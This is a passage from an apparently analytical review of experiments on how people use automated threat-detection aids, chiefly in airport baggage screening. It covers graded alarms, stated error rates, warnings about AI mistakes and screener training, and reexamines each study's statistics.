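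An airport could also show the frame only after the screener has searched the image. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* cites an experiment by Kunar in which people searching mammograms did better when the marks appeared only after they had examined the image. For bags, this would protect the search for knives but add some time to every alarm.

An aid could also report a threat without marking a location, so that it could never mark the wrong one. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, a dissertation by Goh (2005), compared a green circle around the suspected object with a green border around the whole image. People relied on the circle more sensibly than on the border, and they spent more time looking at the target. Leaving out the location would therefore remove much of the aid's benefit.

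Missing slightly more knives may be acceptable if screeners find more bombs. In Moher and colleagues' task, correct and wrong marks affected the same kind of target, so the overall hit rate shows whether the aid was worth having. With an explosives detector, screeners find more bombs but miss more guns and knives. Adding up the threats found would count a bomb and a pocketknife equally, although an airport presumably considers the bomb more serious.

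### Alarms on plausible and implausible objects

An ordinary false alarm may also affect a screener differently depending on what the aid has marked. An alarm on a pen that resembles a knife seems more excusable than one on a pair of socks. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to these two kinds of false alarm (*Some cues are more equal than others*, 2020).

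The researchers showed 120 psychology students 256 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. For some students, the aid's false alarms fell on objects shaped like a weapon, such as part of a roller that resembled a gun. For the others, they fell on objects that did not look like weapons, such as a plastic box. The aid judged either 91% or 72% of the images correctly, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Half of the students also read an explanation of why the aid might fail.

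| | Plausible false alarms | Implausible false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Threshold for reporting a target (c) | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| Compliance with all alarms | 79% | 70% |

Students complied more when the false alarms were plausible. (The article's abstract reports the reverse, but its results and discussion both support this.) They did so mainly because they mistook the marked objects for threats, not because they were more tolerant of the aid. Under the normal model, the averages imply that students with plausible false alarms called about 19% of harmless bags dangerous, compared with 7% in the other group, while their hit rates were similar at about 90% and 87%.

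Trust ratings, compliance with correct alarms and reliance on the system when it gives no alarm would be better signs of tolerance. Trust did not differ between the two groups, and reliance did not differ significantly (p = 0.104). Chavaillaz and colleagues do not report compliance with correct alarms separately, but the similar hit rates suggest that foolish-looking errors did not lead students to dismiss many real threats.

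This conflicts with earlier work by Madhavan and colleagues, in which people trusted an aid less after it made errors that were easy to spot. The Swiss team suggest that their students may have expected software to process images differently from people, so an odd mistake did not surprise them. The plausible and implausible objects also differed only modestly. On a scale from 0 to 1, people in a pilot study had rated them 0.40 and 0.25 respectively, so even the "plausible" objects were not very convincing.

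Plausible errors therefore did more harm in this task, even though they make an aid look more competent. Among miscues, however, implausible ones could do more harm. A plausible miscue would at least send the dangerous bag to a search, whereas a screener might dismiss an implausible one and clear the bag. Chavaillaz and colleagues call for experiments on the plausibility of miscues and misses, which they did not test.

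Explaining the aid's weaknesses did not help students detect more threats (p = 0.540), and it did not change their trust, compliance or reliance. It increased the time they took to report a target from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds, and with the less reliable aid it added about a second to the time they took to decide that a bag was harmless. The only benefit was that students whose aid was unreliable and made implausible errors reported a slightly lower workload.

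The explanation was short, gave no examples, and emphasised that the software may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike. That describes the plausible errors well but would not have helped a student understand why the aid had marked a plastic box. Chavaillaz and colleagues think more extensive training with examples and feedback might work better.

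## Telling operators how the system errs

To weigh the cost of an error, a screener has to know how likely it is. Researchers have tried to teach operators this with graded alarms, stated error rates, lessons about the software and general warnings. Reminders that an AI makes mistakes have sometimes led people to accept less of its wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, but only in a task they could do well alone. The other methods had clearer effects on what people knew, or how they rated the aid, than on how well they made decisions. Operators in the four main studies were not told how much worse a miss was than a false alarm.

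### Graded alarms for subway baggage

Most aids give the same alarm whether the software's confidence is high or low. A graded alarm also shows the confidence level. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared the two formats on simulated subway baggage. The study recruited 21 graduate students at Tsinghua University and analysed data from 18. Participants had nine seconds to judge each image, and 30% of the images contained a prohibited item such as a gun, a knife or scissors.

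The aid classified 70%, 80% or 90% of the images correctly. Six students worked at each accuracy level, and Zhou told them which level they had. Each student judged 100 images with each of three displays. The two-level alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results. The third display hid every image the aid judged safe, and students rechecked only the rest. Zhou calls this "automated decision", and it is the same as the alarm-only viewing that Smiths Detection promotes.

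Zhou's planned numbers of messages imply that the following shares of images contained a prohibited item.

| Message | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level alarm: "Danger" | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Two-level alarm: "Safe" | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Graded alarm: "Danger" | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Graded alarm: "Warning" | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Graded alarm: "Possible safe" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
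| Graded alarm: "Safe" | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Images with one of the two middle messages | 64 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

A student who knew only that the aid was 70% accurate could easily have overestimated its alarms, half of which were false.

With the 90% accurate aid, students did better with the two-level alarm, reaching a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8, compared with 1.87 with the graded alarm and 2.56 for the aid alone. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the formats did not differ significantly. Judging from the published statistics, sensitivity at these two levels averaged about 0.26 higher with the graded alarm, but with six people per group, a difference had to reach about 0.6 to be significant. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate aids, but the detection results hardly support this. The detection analysis excluded alarm-only viewing because hiding images changes the task.

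The result at 90% is puzzling because a graded alarm contains all the information in a two-level alarm. A screener can recover the two-level alarm by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". The extra levels should be especially useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that a miss is ten times as bad as a needless search and the screener can't see the image. With the 90% accurate aid, the best policy under the two-level alarm is to search only after "Danger", which does as much harm as 37 needless searches per 100 bags. Under the graded alarm, the best policy is to search after every level except "Safe", which reduces the harm to the equivalent of 24.

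The drop is also too large for the middle messages to explain directly. If students leaned towards neither answer, a fall in d′ from 2.8 to 1.87 would mean about ten more mistakes per 100 images. Only 16 images carried a middle message, so students would have had to misjudge most of those. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion, which might have affected how students judged the other images. The drop might also be due to chance.

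Even the significant difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap in d′ of roughly 0.4 to 1.5. Zhou excluded one student whose accuracy fell below the aid's and does not explain the other two exclusions. In groups of six, these exclusions could matter a great deal. The online abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* also reports a significant overall advantage for one alarm type (F = 10.88), while the full article reports none (F = 0.93, p = 0.351), although both describe 18 people. The interaction between format and accuracy appears in both versions, so it is the safer result, but it needs to be tested in a much larger experiment.

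Stated trust roughly followed the aid's accuracy. Students with the 70% accurate aid had the least faith in alarm-only viewing and felt they had to check every "safe" image themselves. Those with the 90% accurate aid rated alarm-only viewing highest on all five trust scales. But only one of the 15 comparisons between displays was significant, and 15 tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time. In the interviews, which are more informative here, the students with the least accurate aid said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

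### Which error rate to state

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from misses. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people from Dalhousie University in Canada search sonar images, half of which contained naval mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers told some participants specifically about the aid's false alarms.

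The researchers changed the aid's threshold partway through but kept its accuracy at 83%. Each participant worked with both settings, in varying order, and received no feedback after training.

| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses on 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms that were correct (PPV) | 87% | 79% |
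| Silences that were correct (NPV) | 80% | 88% |
| Threshold for reporting a mine (c), uninformed group | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Threshold for reporting a mine (c), informed group | 1.12 | 1.09 |

The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms. The informed group's threshold for reporting a mine hardly changed, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.021). Mines were equally common under both settings, so participants had little reason to report more of them overall. The informed group probably discounted some of the extra alarms.

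Discounting alarms helps only if people discount the false ones, and the informed participants were not significantly better at telling mines from harmless objects. Knocton and colleagues did not analyse responses to alarms separately from responses when there was no alarm, so the informed group may have rejected correct alarms along with false ones. The aid did not improve accuracy in the two groups combined. Participants classified about 84% of images correctly in their second block without it and 81–82% with it.

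The informed group nevertheless reported more trust in the aid (p = 0.040). This is odd, because the instructions made the aid sound worse than it was. Participants were told to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine. The rates across all trials were 12% and 6%. The script printed in the article also links the high setting with detecting fewer mines, although the aid found 45 of 50 at that setting and 39 at the other. This may be an error in the article, but if participants heard it, it misled them about misses. Honesty about errors may raise trust regardless of the error rates given.

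Which rates operators are told also affects how well they use a system. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three kinds of information about an aid that called out "Danger". Its 60 participants used the aid while steering a simulated swarm of drones and looking for people in the drones' photographs. Participants told the aid's predictive values or its overall accuracy used it more appropriately, and scored higher, than those told its hit rate and the share of harmless scenes it classified correctly.

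The likely reason is that people can act on predictive values directly, but must first combine a hit rate with the prevalence, which most people find hard. The screeners in Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment knew the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate and still dismissed many correct alarms. The experiment had no comparison group that wasn't told these rates, so it is unclear whether knowing them helped.

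Predictive values still need careful interpretation. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport aid whose alarms are correct only 16% of the time. They add that, leaving costs aside, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 alarmed bags, but the officer does not know which 16 those are.

People can also learn error rates from experience. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted products with an aid whose cues were right either 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers set the difficulty so that students working alone would be more accurate than the worse aid and less accurate than the better one. All the students received feedback in training, and half kept receiving it afterwards.

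Continued feedback led students to trust the better aid more, follow it more and make better decisions, but it did not make them follow the worse aid less. Some use of the worse aid was reasonable, since a cue that is right 70% of the time still carries information. Still, the result suggests that feedback corrects undue distrust better than it corrects undue trust. A checkpoint could not easily provide the same feedback about misses.

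### What airport screeners learned about the software

Professional screeners can learn more about the software without using it better. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (2025), Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive either basic or detailed information about the newer software that detects many kinds of prohibited item. The screeners then took a knowledge test, explained the software's correct and incorrect suggestions on X-ray images, and rated their trust in it.

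The detailed information improved scores on the knowledge test, but the researchers found no improvement in the screeners' explanations, which were meant to reveal their mental models (their ideas of how the software arrives at a result). The screeners had apparently learned facts they could not apply to a particular bag. Similarly, students in the earlier experiment gained almost nothing from reading why an aid might fail.

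Detailed information did not increase trust overall either. Among the screeners who received it, those who liked dealing with technology trusted the software more. Staufer and colleagues infer that details may increase these screeners' trust and reduce that of others. Another possible explanation is that people who like technology trust the software more whatever they read. Telling the two apart would require comparing this relationship with the one in the other group, and with about 16 people per group that comparison would be very uncertain.

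The experiment detected no effects on understanding or trust, but this is weak evidence that detailed information does nothing. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for a short briefing. The tests also measured explanations and ratings, so they don't show whether a better-informed screener would reject more false alarms. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions, or letting screeners practise with it.

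### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

The clearest effects on decisions come from a medical task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. An AI labelled the first 60 samples "positive" or "negative" and got ten wrong, all with the same 60–40 mixture of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

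In the first experiment, some of the 175 students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others learned that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people respectively, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also included people who read the warning but never received advice. The table shows how often participants misjudged the samples. The middle column covers samples with the opposite 60–40 mixture, which the AI labelled correctly.

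| Information | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
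| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but their first experiment does not establish this. Students who read "20% wrong" accepted wrong advice less often than students given no figure, and the difference was significant in the second half of the advised samples. The error and accuracy wordings did not differ significantly from each other; the gap was 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 19 points in the expected one. Vicente and Matute also describe earlier work by Kim and Song, in which people given any performance figure accepted less advice, and the wording made no difference.

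Mentioning errors probably made people look at the samples more carefully, and looking was enough to find the right answer. The figure does not seem to have worked by teaching people how often the AI erred. When Vicente and Matute asked the students afterwards to estimate the error rate, those given no figure came closest, at 22% against a true rate of 17%, even though they had followed the most wrong advice. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%.

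The general warning cut errors after wrong advice by about 13 points in the second experiment and only 3 in the third, where the difference was not significant. Because the experiments used the same warning and much the same procedure, their results are best combined. The average reduction, weighted by precision, is roughly 9 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). A warning probably helps a little but leaves most of the problem in place, since on samples the AI got wrong, warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as people without an AI.

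Vicente and Matute also report that the warning in the third experiment protected people once the AI was off. Unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this protection is uncertain too.

The warnings did not noticeably lead people to reject correct advice. Errors on the similar samples stayed between 3% and 7% in all the groups with an AI. In the third experiment, warned participants made fewer of these errors with an AI than without one (5% compared with 13%), so they evidently still benefited from the AI when it was right. But anyone who looked at these samples would usually have agreed with the correct advice anyway. A screener facing a cluttered bag cannot separate good advice from bad as easily, and a warning might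 only make them dismiss more of both. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias reduced trust in a fair model.

These experiments also tested whether people reject an error more readily when it seems more harmful. Depending on the version, the AI wrongly called healthy tissue diseased or diseased tissue healthy. Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the second kind of advice more, because following it would leave a patient untreated. Participants did tend to make more errors when the AI called healthy tissue diseased, but the effect was significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.003), where the comparison was unplanned, and not in the later ones (p = 0.269 and p = 0.060).

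Even a firm result could reflect general caution about missing cases rather than deference to the AI, because the effect of error type in the third experiment did not differ significantly between people with and without an AI. Vicente and Matute also acknowledge that participants, who were never asked, may have considered the two errors equally serious. They suggest that future experiments give each error its own consequences.

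### Likelihood and cost together

Of the four main studies, only Vicente and Matute's offers evidence that information helped people reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. In that study, simply reminding people that the system could be wrong worked about as well as giving them a percentage, though the two were tested in separate experiments.

Knowing an aid's average error rate can make a screener more or less willing to follow it, but the screener can't use that rate to identify which alarms are wrong. That requires information about the particular bag. Graded alarms provide some, as do explanations that let people check a result, such as saliency maps. Wang and colleagues' participants accepted less wrong advice when the explanations were saliency maps than when they were similar instances. The case for graded alarms still rests mainly on arithmetic, because the students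 in Zhou's study did not clearly benefit from them.

None of the four research teams describes telling operators how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Zhou asked students to be as accurate as possible and discusses the more serious consequences of missing a dangerous item only when interpreting the results. Knocton and colleagues gave a number for false alarms but only a vague statement about misses, and did not say how serious either error was. Wiczorek and Meyer set the same ten-point penalty for both errors in their feedback experiment.

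Accurate error rates could do harm if screeners aren't also told how much worse a miss is than a needless search. A screener who learns that four in five alarms from the CT-based detector in the earlier example are false might well conclude that most alarms deserve little attention. Yet a screener who could not see the image should search every bag that triggers an alarm as long as a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless search. The briefing could add that about one in 313 bags that trigger no alarm holds explosives, so searching those bags without seeing the image makes sense only if a miss is more than 312 times as bad.

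An experiment could test this by telling one group of screeners the system's predictive values, another how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, a third both and a fourth neither. If screeners dismiss alarms because they underrate the seriousness of a miss, learning how serious it is should raise compliance even when they already know that most alarms are false. If they dismiss alarms because they see nothing suspicious inside the frame, neither kind of information is likely to help much.
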